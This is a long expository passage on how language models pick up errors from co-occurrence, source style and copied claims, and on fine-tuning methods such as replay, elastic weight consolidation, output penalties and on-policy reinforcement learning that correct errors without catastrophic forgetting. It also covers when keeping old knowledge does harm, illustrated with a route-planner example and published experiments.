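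In natural text, there is the further problem that words can appear together often without any document making the false claim. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. They then tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models trained on it. When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London instead of Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

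In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The figure was 95 percent for the facts whose correct answer ranked lowest by how often it appeared with the subject. That is less striking than it looks, because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a correct answer that hardly ever does. Better evidence is that, for these facts, the model's wrong answer appeared on average in 26 percent of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the correct answer appeared in about 1 percent.

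Larger models made fewer errors overall but still did worse on facts whose words rarely appeared together. Kang and Choi saw the same pattern in a smaller test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unpublished training data. Fine-tuning GPT-J on a set of facts with the most frequent pairings removed helped it memorise rare facts in that set but did not help with other rare facts.

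These results are correlations, and rare facts may be harder for other reasons. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal model of how frequency could cause such errors. In this model, a more common association from training can compete with the correct answer even when a detail in the prompt rules out that association.

### Style and source

As the previous section showed, the log loss has no term for the reliability of a source. But a training text may contain clues to its reliability, such as its style or its publisher's name, and a network can learn to respond to them.

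In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two incompatible biographies of each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Five texts in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on all ten texts and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Each fact had only one alternative in the test, so mass splitting could not favour either version.

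The model preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style version for 63.9 percent of facts. It preferred newspapers to social media for 60.7 percent, and correct spelling to poor spelling for 59.5 percent. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The test sentences were short and plain, which might have favoured the newspaper version, but when the researchers rewrote them in the style of a novel, the model still preferred newspapers, at 64.8 percent. Three other models with about 7 billion weights also preferred newspapers to social media, though the margins varied widely.

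Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of these people, they added unattributed texts that supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, they included only one text from each group. The model came to prefer the better-supported group's claims about these remaining people too. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

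The same method could reverse the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when the added texts supported both equally, and the model preferred novels when the texts supported them nine times to one. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't prove that the original preference arose the same way during the much longer initial training.

A network can also learn to rely more on later statements from a source that has been reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions of whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two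 meaningless tags. Those with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without any questions or answers. All the new definitions were correct, but the model later answered questions about an alias better when its definition had carried the reliable tag. The training loss was almost the same with and without that tag, so the model had learned the text of the definitions about equally well, and the tag affected how much it used them elsewhere. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones.

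One result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. When they trained it on both sets of data together, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

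*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when documents in a prompt conflict, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. The paper did not test training, but Li and colleagues' experiments suggest a related danger there, because their model favoured sources that agreed with the majority of the data. If most pages repeat the same mistake, training could teach a network to discount a source that correctly contradicts them, including on other subjects.

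### When agreement is evidence

Documents that copy one another add no evidence by agreeing, like the shopkeeper's repeated messages in the first section. Agreement between independent documents is evidence, and it is stronger when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose three independent pages give the same year for the opening of North Bridge. Each page has a 0.9 chance of being right, and a wrong page is equally likely to give any of twelve wrong years. The chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 0.729, and the chance that all three give the same wrong year is 12 × (0.1/12)³, or about 0.000007. The odds that the shared answer is right are about 105,000 to 1. With only one possible wrong year, they would be 729 to 1.

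Independent errors resemble Krestnikov's random ones, because they rarely agree and are hard to predict. Copied errors can resemble his coherent ones, particularly when their source applies one false rule throughout, as an outdated textbook, a faulty conversion program or someone planting false claims might. Krestnikov points out that such coordinated errors would also escape filters that check for diversity among errors.

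Checking for internal consistency doesn't expose the false account either, because a planner that reads only pages derived from one wrong map can build a simple, consistent world model that predicts new pages from the same source very well. Before training, engineers can reduce this risk by tracing where documents got their claims and counting independent origins instead of pages. They can also test the claims against outside observations, such as traffic counts on the bridge.

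Training data can include such tests. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c looks as orderly as the correct one, but it fails when someone puts in numbers: it gives 11 for 3 × (2 + 5), which is 21. When Krestnikov added checks that linked problems with coherent errors to other areas of mathematics, the share of pairs in which his smallest model preferred the correct solution rose from 47 to 71 percent. In the 86-million-parameter model, it rose from 51 to 60 percent. He measured only pair accuracy, so mass splitting may account for some of the improvement.

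## How can training correct an error without erasing other knowledge?

Engineers have to design fine-tuning to protect a network's other knowledge. They can mix in old examples, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for those examples, or penalise changes in the network's outputs. Since 2025, several groups have also found that networks forget less when trained on their own answers, though researchers disagree about why.

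### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing old examples in with the new ones. In the earlier two-weight example, training on a four-minute trip over the river road and the bridge, (1, 1), moved the planner's weights from (2, 0) to (3, 1) and spoiled its correct two-minute prediction for (1, 0), the trip that stops at the river. If training also includes the shorter trip, the total loss is

½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)² + ½(w₁ − 2)²

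Only the weights (2, 2), which assign the whole delay to the bridge, reduce this to zero.

A large model has too much old training data to repeat, so engineers replay a sample. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, which answers questions about images, on three tasks in turn. They measured forgetting as the average gap between the model's best accuracy on a task and its accuracy at the end. Replay at a ratio of 25 percent cut forgetting from 4.4 points to 2.8. It also lowered the average final accuracy from 70.5 to 69.9 percent, mainly because the model learned the last task less well.

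### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old examples with a summary of how much each weight mattered to them. It follows from Bayes' rule. Let A be the old data, B the new data and θ the weights. If A and B are independent once the weights are fixed, then

ln P(θ|A, B) = ln P(B|θ) + ln P(θ|A) − ln P(B|A)

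The first term on the right is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the old data showed about the weights, but nobody can compute it in full for a large network. The method approximates it in three steps:

1. Training on A ended at weights θ* that roughly maximise ln P(θ|A). The slope there is zero, so close to θ* the function falls away like a parabola. This amounts to treating P(θ|A) as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ*.
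2. Ignoring interactions between weights leaves one curvature per weight, so ln P(θ|A) ≈ constant − ½ Σ Hᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².
3. The curvature Hᵢ is roughly the number of old examples times the Fisher information Fᵢ. This is the average of [∂ ln P(y|x, θ)/∂θᵢ]² at θ*, over old inputs x and answers y drawn from the model's own predictions.

The new loss is therefore

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

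In the strict derivation, L_B is the total loss on the new examples and λ is the number of old ones, but engineers usually choose λ by trial and error.

For the two-weight planner, assume that the errors in its timings follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Each Fᵢ is then the average of xᵢ² over the old trips. If all the old trips stopped at the river, only the first weight affected their predictions, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. The penalty becomes (λ/2)(w₁ − 2)², and the loss again reaches zero only at (2, 2). The prediction for (1, 0) stays at two minutes, even though training doesn't reuse any old trips.

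The penalty also depends on how much old evidence there is. Suppose the planner had learned from 1,000 timings of the road and ten separate timings of the bridge that showed no delay. With λ set to the number of old timings, one new four-minute trip raises the road's weight by only 0.002 and the bridge's by 0.18. The bridge's increase is almost exactly the average delay over eleven crossings, ten with no delay and one with a two-minute delay. This is sensible if the slow crossing was a fluke. If repairs began this morning, the ten earlier crossings are out of date, but the penalty still counts them.

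Elastic weight consolidation also makes errors because it ignores interactions between weights. If every old trip had used both the road and the bridge, only the sum of their weights would have mattered. Changing the weights from (2, 0) to (1, 1) would then leave every old prediction unchanged, but the method would still penalise the change.

### Penalising changes in outputs

Engineers can instead compare the new model's answers with the old model's and add a penalty for any difference:

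L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β × average over chosen inputs x of D(π₀(·|x)‖π(·|x))

Here π₀(·|x) and π(·|x) are the old and new models' probabilities for the possible answers to x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs old inputs but not their correct answers, because the old model supplies the answers. Elastic weight consolidation approximates this penalty when the changes in the weights are small.

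What the penalty protects depends on which inputs it covers. If it covers the planner's trip to the river, it equals (β/2)(w₁ − 2)² and training again ends at (2, 2). If it covers only the new trip, it works against the correction. With β at 1, training then stops at (2.5, 0.5), where the planner predicts three minutes for the new trip and two and a half for the trip to the river, so half of the error and half of the damage remain.

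*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested output penalties on models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. With the penalty's strength, β, set to 0.001, the models learned the new task slightly better than with standard fine-tuning but still forgot a significant amount. Adding approximate replay, which uses stand-in data for the original training set, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold compared with standard fine-tuning, and the models learned the new task equally well. With β at 0.01, the combination nearly eliminated forgetting but slowed learning a little.

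### Training on the model's own answers

In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, a model learns from outputs it has just produced. Suppose a planner proposes North Bridge with a probability of 0.5, South Bridge with 0.3, a tunnel with 0.15 and a ferry with 0.05. With North Bridge closed, the other three routes all work. If training only removes the failures, the planner keeps its relative preferences among the rest, and the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

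Q(y) = P(y) / P(correct)

This is Bayesian conditioning, with "the answer is correct" as the evidence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, the conditioned distribution has the smallest divergence D(Q‖P) from the original. In the example, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the planner instead learned from a guide who always recommends the ferry, which is equally correct, it would be 3.0 nats. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent, under idealised conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

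Their experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, trained to pick up a can. For each task, they used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train many versions with different settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between improving on the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new task and left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the new task but made the models worse at old ones, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

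To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different solutions were perfect. They checked which measure of change best predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

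| Change between the old and new model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, D(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, D(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Internal activity, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence on the new task gave an R² of 0.71. This is useful because engineers can measure the divergence during training without any old data. Even the measure closest to elastic weight consolidation did much worse than either KL divergence, which is evidence against weight penalties.

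If the divergence is what matters, supervised training should do as well as reinforcement learning when its examples come from the right distribution. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the original model, and supervised training on labels drawn from it forgot less than reinforcement learning. They did not test this in a language model, where nobody can calculate that distribution. However, a model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched its trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

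### How fresh must the answers be?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. After supervised training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.1 points on the test but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on the test and lost none on the other tasks.

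It is surprising that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised training, because a standard argument predicts the opposite. Supervised training minimises the divergence D(target‖model), which becomes large when the model misses something in the target, so it should preserve old abilities that the target includes. Reinforcement learning minimises D(model‖target), which mainly discourages answers outside the target and may let the model lose some of the good answers within it.

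Chen and colleagues simulated supervised training and reinforcement learning with bell curves. The target had an "old" hump for prior knowledge and a "new" hump for the task. When the model had a single hump that started on the old one, the standard argument held. By the time the model's overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, supervised training had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old hump and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. They then gave the model two humps, one near the old hump and the other some distance from the new one. Supervised training stretched the model's second hump and drew probability from its first, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hump. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump toward the new one and left the first largely intact. When they moved the new hump further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as well.

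Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues used Qwen models to test versions that need less. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the new-task accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

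The first of these results is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the original model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the correct distribution closest to that model, so the examples had the right target. Yet the trained models moved far from the original. On MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B reached a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for reinforcement learning. A good target is evidently not enough if the model trains on only a few samples per question, since it can learn those samples too closely.

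### The dispute over the cause

All three groups found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and that it did not need an explicit KL penalty to do so, with one exception in Chen and colleagues' Llama results. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small KL divergence that on-policy training produces. Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data but doubt that KL divergence fully explains the advantage, because its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 in their experiments. That figure pools different tasks, and one arithmetic task produced divergences many times larger than MMLU did without proportionally more forgetting, so the correlation within a single task may be stronger.

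Lai and colleagues give a third explanation. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so it makes no reward-based update when all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong, whereas supervised training pushes the weights towards the given answer every time. The other two groups instead take the claim to be about negative examples or the method of comparing rewards, and report that simpler algorithms without those features forgot just as little. But those algorithms also learn nothing from a question when every sampled answer fails, so the experiments don't rule out the explanation in its current form.

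In Lai and colleagues' main experiment, forgetting after seven image tasks in a row averaged 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 with GRPO. But the supervised runs used a learning rate, or step size, ten times larger, which weakens the comparison. GRPO also learned one medical task much less well, reaching 41.3 percent compared with 62.2 percent with supervised training, and learning less may have disturbed the older tasks less.

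The most direct objection comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which reran Chen and colleagues' Llama experiment on MMLU and found settings at which supervised fine-tuning matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5 7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Choosing settings by new-task accuracy alone would therefore make supervised training look worse than it needs to be. The objection applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which already compared the best trade-offs over a range of settings, although that range may not have included low enough learning rates.

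Other work supports parts of each account. *TMS* (2026) found that training methods caused more forgetting when they moved the model further from the original on new-task prompts. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning hardly affected instruction following in a family of DeepSeek models. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, but they fell less in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit from size in models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

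In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample to *RL's Razor*. Their model trained with reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence but kept more of its old abilities. This is a weak test, because they measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from a model that had already gone through supervised training.

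Some of the forgetting may come from how the training answers are worded. If they always say "four" instead of "4", they are correct, but the model also learns a preference that the task doesn't require. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* that, in a simple model, learning such a preference can cause wrong answers on an old task the model had mastered. Reinforcement learning that rewarded every correct wording equally caused no such errors, provided the model started with no preference among the wordings.

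### What staying close protects

Every one of these methods can preserve an old error, because each relies on a stand-in for "knowledge worth keeping":

| Method | What it assumes is worth protecting | How an error can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whatever the replayed examples contain | The sample includes old reports that North Bridge is open. |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The weights on which the old predictions depended most | A weight can be important to false predictions as well as true ones. |
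| Output penalty | All the old model's answers to the chosen inputs | The old model's wrong answer becomes a target for the new one. |
| On-policy training | The old model's preferences among rewarded answers | The reward never tests the false belief. |

An output penalty most strongly resists correcting confident errors. Suppose it covers the question of whether North Bridge is closed, and the correct probability of closure is now 0.99. Moving to that probability produces a divergence of 1.61 nats for a planner that started at even odds, and 4.59 nats for one that was 99.9 percent sure the bridge was open. The second planner's penalty is the same whether its confidence came from a thousand traffic counts or a thousand copies of one wrong page. Engineers can leave the bridge out of the penalised inputs, but only if they already know about the error. Lai and colleagues similarly warn that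 methods that preserve a model's behaviour can also preserve its biases and unsafe abilities.

On-policy training has a further limit, because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If the model gives the only correct answer a probability p, supervised training pushes that answer's logit up by 1 − p, as an earlier section showed. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which here is p itself, and its average push is

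∂p/∂z = p(1 − p)

This is the supervised push multiplied by p. Liang and colleagues prove the same relationship for groups of equivalent answers in their simple model. When p is one in a million, the push is a million times weaker than the supervised one. A system that samples 64 answers per attempt, as Shenfeld and colleagues' did, would then find a correct one about once in 15,600 attempts and receive no reward to learn from in nearly all the others. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution also assumes that the original model gives correct answers some probability.

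Lai and colleagues saw the effect when they trained only on questions the model had never answered correctly in its initial samples. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They also tried removing questions that earned too little reward before training, which were between 19 and 63 percent of the data, depending on the task. Average accuracy dropped from 60.0 to 57.5 percent and forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, so the removed questions had been somewhat useful. The model may have learned to answer some of them later in training.

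This limit matters most for facts that a model cannot work out. A planner can guess that a bridge is closed, since there are only two possibilities, but it is unlikely to guess the wording of a new permit rule. Self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method, can avoid this problem. A copy of the model receives the correct answer in its prompt. The model being trained writes its own answer without that help, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the copy's. The model can therefore learn from the rule even if it would never have produced it. Joshi and colleagues found the method less sensitive to its settings than supervised fine-tuning, although some settings still caused substantial forgetting for little extra gain.

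## When does keeping old knowledge do harm?

The methods in the previous section all treat any loss of past performance as harmful. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, object that training a model to keep all its past performance assumes that the future will resemble the past. Suppose North Bridge closes for good after 300 days of use. A route planner that trains on one report per day, and gives every report equal weight, will after 100 days of closure still estimate a 0.75 probability that the bridge is open. After 300 days of closure, its estimate will be 0.5.

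### The cost of starting afresh

The objection depends on what one measures. Stability, as defined in the first section, concerns what a model knew before the revision. Average lifelong error, which Kumar and colleagues proposed as the aim of continual learning in 2025, covers only what comes next:

ALE = (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(θₙ, oₙ₊₁)]

Here θₙ stands for the model's weights after n steps, oₙ₊₁ for the next observation and ℓ for the error on it. E is the average over randomness in the data and training, and T is the total number of steps. Under this measure, old knowledge has value only if it helps the model predict the next observation.

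Lanzillotta and colleagues compare two extreme ways of learning. They call each period in which the world stays the same a task, and both learners know when a new task begins. In joint-task learning, the model keeps its weights and trains on all the data so far, which amounts to replay with unlimited memory. In independent-task learning, the model resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on the current data. Both get the same amount of computation. Three quantities describe the difference between them:

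- Transfer efficiency is the independent learner's average error on a task minus the joint learner's. If it is positive, keeping the past helped.
- Instability is how much higher the joint learner's error remains once both have finished learning the task.
- Transient error is the average amount by which a learner's error exceeds its own final level during the task.

If I stands for instability and δ for transient error, then

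transfer efficiency = −I + (δ_independent − δ_joint)

Suppose that a learner starting afresh incurs 4 extra units of loss in total, early in the task. The joint learner avoids this initial loss, but its old data raises its loss by 0.02 at every step. Over a task of N steps, the transfer efficiency is 4/N − 0.02, which is 0.02 for 100 steps, zero for 200 and −0.01 for 400. Retention therefore helps in tasks shorter than 200 steps and does harm in longer ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this threshold the critical task duration. Their general formula divides the difference between the two learners' total transient errors by the instability, with both averaged over tasks. Here it gives (4 − 0)/0.02, or 200. If the joint learner also incurred 1 unit of loss while adapting, the critical duration would be (4 − 1)/0.02, or 150.

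The formula gives a threshold only if the instability is positive. If the old data do no lasting harm, a longer task shrinks the advantage of keeping them but doesn't turn it into a disadvantage.

Suppose the river road from earlier sections takes two minutes during one task, then four minutes during a second task of the same length. A joint learner that gives both periods equal weight settles on three minutes, so its loss in the second task levels off at ½(3 − 4)², or 0.5. With a step size of 0.25, each learner closes a quarter of the remaining gap to its target at every step. The independent learner starts again from zero and has a total transient error of 18.3, compared with 5.1 for the joint learner, which moves from two minutes to three. Dividing the difference by 0.5 gives a critical duration of about 26 steps.

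Another learner could keep its weights but drop the old data, as in ordinary fine-tuning. It would move from two minutes to four with a total loss of 4.6 and no lasting error, which is better than both other learners. Lanzillotta and colleagues discuss this variant but leave it out of their benchmark tests. Where the joint learner did well, we can't tell from those tests how much of the benefit came from the old data and how much from the old weights.

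### Tests on images and robots

The three benchmarks are sequences of tasks. CLEAR contains photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, with one task per year. In MD5, a network classifies cars, then aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. In MT10, a simulated robot arm learns ten skills, starting with closing a drawer and ending with picking up an object and placing it. The table gives average accuracy, or average success rate for the robot, over the whole course of learning.

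| Benchmark | Independent learner | Joint learner | Effect of keeping the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 points |
| MD5 | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 points |
| MT10 | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 points |

The robot result is weaker evidence about outdated knowledge than the size of the effect suggests. The joint learner's skills never contradicted one another, because closing a drawer works the same way throughout and the learner received a label for the current task. But it had to spread the same number of updates over as many as ten skills, while the independent learner used them all on one, so the harm could come from limited training rather than from old beliefs.

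Robot tasks trained in pairs also affected each other unequally. Joint training with almost any other task improved drawer closing, while joint training with most other tasks made pushing worse. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that an agent could exploit this by first learning a skill that joint training harms, alone, and then adding one that benefits from joint training.

Lanzillotta and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to a real conflict. For each task, they gave random wrong labels to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the same picture could have different labels in different tasks. In a milder version, they kept the labels but scrambled some of the pixels. As they had predicted, instability was higher with the changed labels. Larger changes reduced the benefit of keeping old data at every task length.

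They also tested whether the benefit shrinks as tasks get longer. On CLEAR, increasing each task from 3,000 steps to 12,000 reduced the joint learner's advantage from 21.6 points to 9.1. For learners that have finished learning, the theory predicts that the advantage falls in inverse proportion to task length, which would have left 5.4 points. The independent learner was still improving, which may explain the difference. Longer tasks did not turn the advantage into a disadvantage on any of the three benchmarks. The theory predicts no such reversal on CLEAR, where instability was close to zero, and on MD5 and MT10 the joint learner was already behind at the shortest duration tested.

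A robot can retain old skills without losing its ability to learn new ones. In *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026), a method that protected earlier skills reached a 93.2 percent success rate on a sequence of ten tasks presented twice, with almost no forgetting, compared with 93.3 percent for training on each task separately. On a more varied set of tasks, the method also avoided forgetting on average, but its final success rate was 69.4 percent. According to the paper, a low forgetting score is not enough to show that a system is doing well, because a system can retain nearly everything it has learned and still learn new tasks poorly.

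### How far back to remember

A system can also keep recent data and discard the rest. Suppose the true travel time on the river road drifts at random from day to day, with a variance of 1, and each day's measurement has an error with a variance of 12. If the planner averages the last W measurements, its expected squared error is

12/W + (W − 1)(2W − 1)/(6W)

Measurement noise contributes 12/W to the planner's error, where W is the number of days of data it uses, so this part shrinks as W increases. The rest of the error comes from out-of-date data and grows with W. The total error is 12 using only today's measurement, 3.5 using six days and 9.9 using thirty. If the road never changed, using thirty days would give an error of 0.4.

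Lanzillotta and colleagues' window algorithm does something similar with whole tasks. It keeps its weights from one task to the next and trains on data from the last W tasks. With a window of one, it is ordinary fine-tuning, and as the window grows, it approaches joint-task learning. For simple models with quadratic losses, they proved that the best window in the long run depends on how the world changes:

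- If the right answers stay within fixed bounds, the learner should keep everything.
- If they move steadily in one direction, it should keep only the current task.
- If they wander at random, it should keep a limited number of recent tasks.

In simulations of random drift, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten steps, 2 when it lasted 100 and 1 when it lasted 1,000. A long task supplies enough data of its own, so the learner needs less data from older tasks. With these windows, the algorithm matched or beat both extremes at every task length.

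This test favours the algorithm because the researchers calculated the windows from the known statistics of the drift. They did not try the algorithm on CLEAR, MD5 or MT10. They also acknowledge that a fixed window becomes unsuitable when the pace of change varies. A real planner would have to estimate that pace, perhaps by comparing hypotheses as in the swapped-coin example.

The best amount of memory also depends on the network. In another simulation, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks that could represent the same functions but had differently scaled weights and learning rates. The instability differed by several orders of magnitude. An engineer therefore needs to study the network as well as the city to decide how much to keep.

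Lanzillotta and colleagues claim that full retention is not always best, not that it is harmful in general. They accept it as the right standard where memory matters for more than current performance. A planner that has to reconstruct last year's routes for an accident inquiry, for example, needs its old data even if keeping it makes today's predictions slightly worse. The researchers add that other goals, such as fairness or good worst-case performance, may call for different ways of learning and remembering. The conflict between retaining old knowledge and adapting also comes partly from limited computation. They note that with unlimited resources, a system could keep all its past information and still adapt.

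### Stale data in learned simulators

Discarding data by age alone can remove knowledge that is still correct. This is a particular problem for systems that plan with a learned simulator of their surroundings. When one part of the world changes, the system must correct that part of its simulator and keep the rest.

Van Seijen and colleagues introduced a test of this ability, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). In a simpler version, from *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), an agent moves around a space with two goals. Reaching goal A earns 4 points and reaching goal B earns 2, so from most places the agent should head for A. Once it has learned to do so, the researchers cut the reward at A to 1 without telling it. They then train it only in a small zone around A that it can't leave,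 but test it from starting points everywhere. To pass, the agent must head for B from nearly everywhere outside the zone, although it has no new data from those places.

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed such tests. These well-known systems from 2019 and 2020 all learn a model and plan with it. Wan and colleagues traced the failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the system draws its training examples. A large buffer still contains many visits to A that earned 4 points, and these contradict the new visits that earn 1.

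*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV2 with a large replay buffer ended up predicting a reward of about 2.5 at A. A model that minimises squared error would predict 2.5 if half its examples of A were stale, because that is the average of the old reward, 4, and the new reward, 1. The agent would then still prefer A, because B earns only 2. On this simple account, B looks better only when fewer than a third of the examples of A are stale.

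A small buffer removed the stale examples, and the prediction at A fell to the correct value of about 1. But all the new experience came from the zone around A, so it also replaced every example from elsewhere, and DreamerV2 forgot the reward at B. On a small grid, agents with either of two larger buffers adapted for a while, when the buffer held mostly new examples of A and still had old examples from everywhere else. Performance fell again as the remaining old examples disappeared.

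Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' solution, local forgetting, chooses what to discard by place as well as age:

1. Early in training, the agent moves at random, and a network learns to represent each situation as a point. Situations one action apart end up close together, and others end up further apart.
2. When a new experience arrives, the system finds all the stored experiences within a fixed distance of it.
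3. If there are already as many of these as a set limit allows, the system deletes the oldest of them and stores the new one.

When the agent revisits an area, its new experiences replace the old ones from that area. Old experiences from other areas stay until the agent returns to them. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of experiences, so for these models the researchers blanked out only the old reward and kept the record of how the agent had moved, which was still correct.

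With local forgetting, both systems adapted to the change, as did a version of Dyna, an older planning method. On one task, Dyna needed about 30,000 stored experiences, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed to adapt.

These experiments changed only rewards. If North Bridge closes, the routes change, and two street corners that were a minute apart may now be twenty minutes apart. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the system would then have to relearn its distances as well. Their tasks were also easy to explore and needed little planning; one of the robot-arm tasks took about 25 actions to reach a goal. Local forgetting also deletes old experiences without checking whether they are wrong, so a run of faulty readings from one place would eventually replace all the correct ones.

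Even when an agent's simulator is accurate, failing to use a correction everywhere can do more harm than not revising at all. Wan and colleagues compared three similar planning methods on a small grid. All three did equally well before the reward changed, but only one adapted. One of the others updated its estimate of a place's value only while the agent was there, so the change at A never affected its estimates for distant places. The other predicted two steps ahead, assuming the agent would keep its old habits. After the change, both earned less than an agent with no simulator. That agent kept going to A and collecting 1 point, while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

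### Losing the ability to learn

Old weights can do harm even when a system has deleted all its old data. A network that trains on one task after another may gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network becomes worse at tasks it has already learned. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues note in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) that such a network often does worse on a new task than one that started with random weights and had the same amount of training.

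*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of plasticity loss. One is that some neurons stop responding. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, its gradient is also zero, so training can't reactivate it. Another is that the running averages kept by the training program may still reflect earlier tasks. A third is that as weights grow, the network tends to memorise examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Researchers have tried resetting inactive neurons, resetting the running averages and penalising weights that move far from their initial values. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which keeps the network close to what it has learned, this penalty keeps it close to its untrained state.

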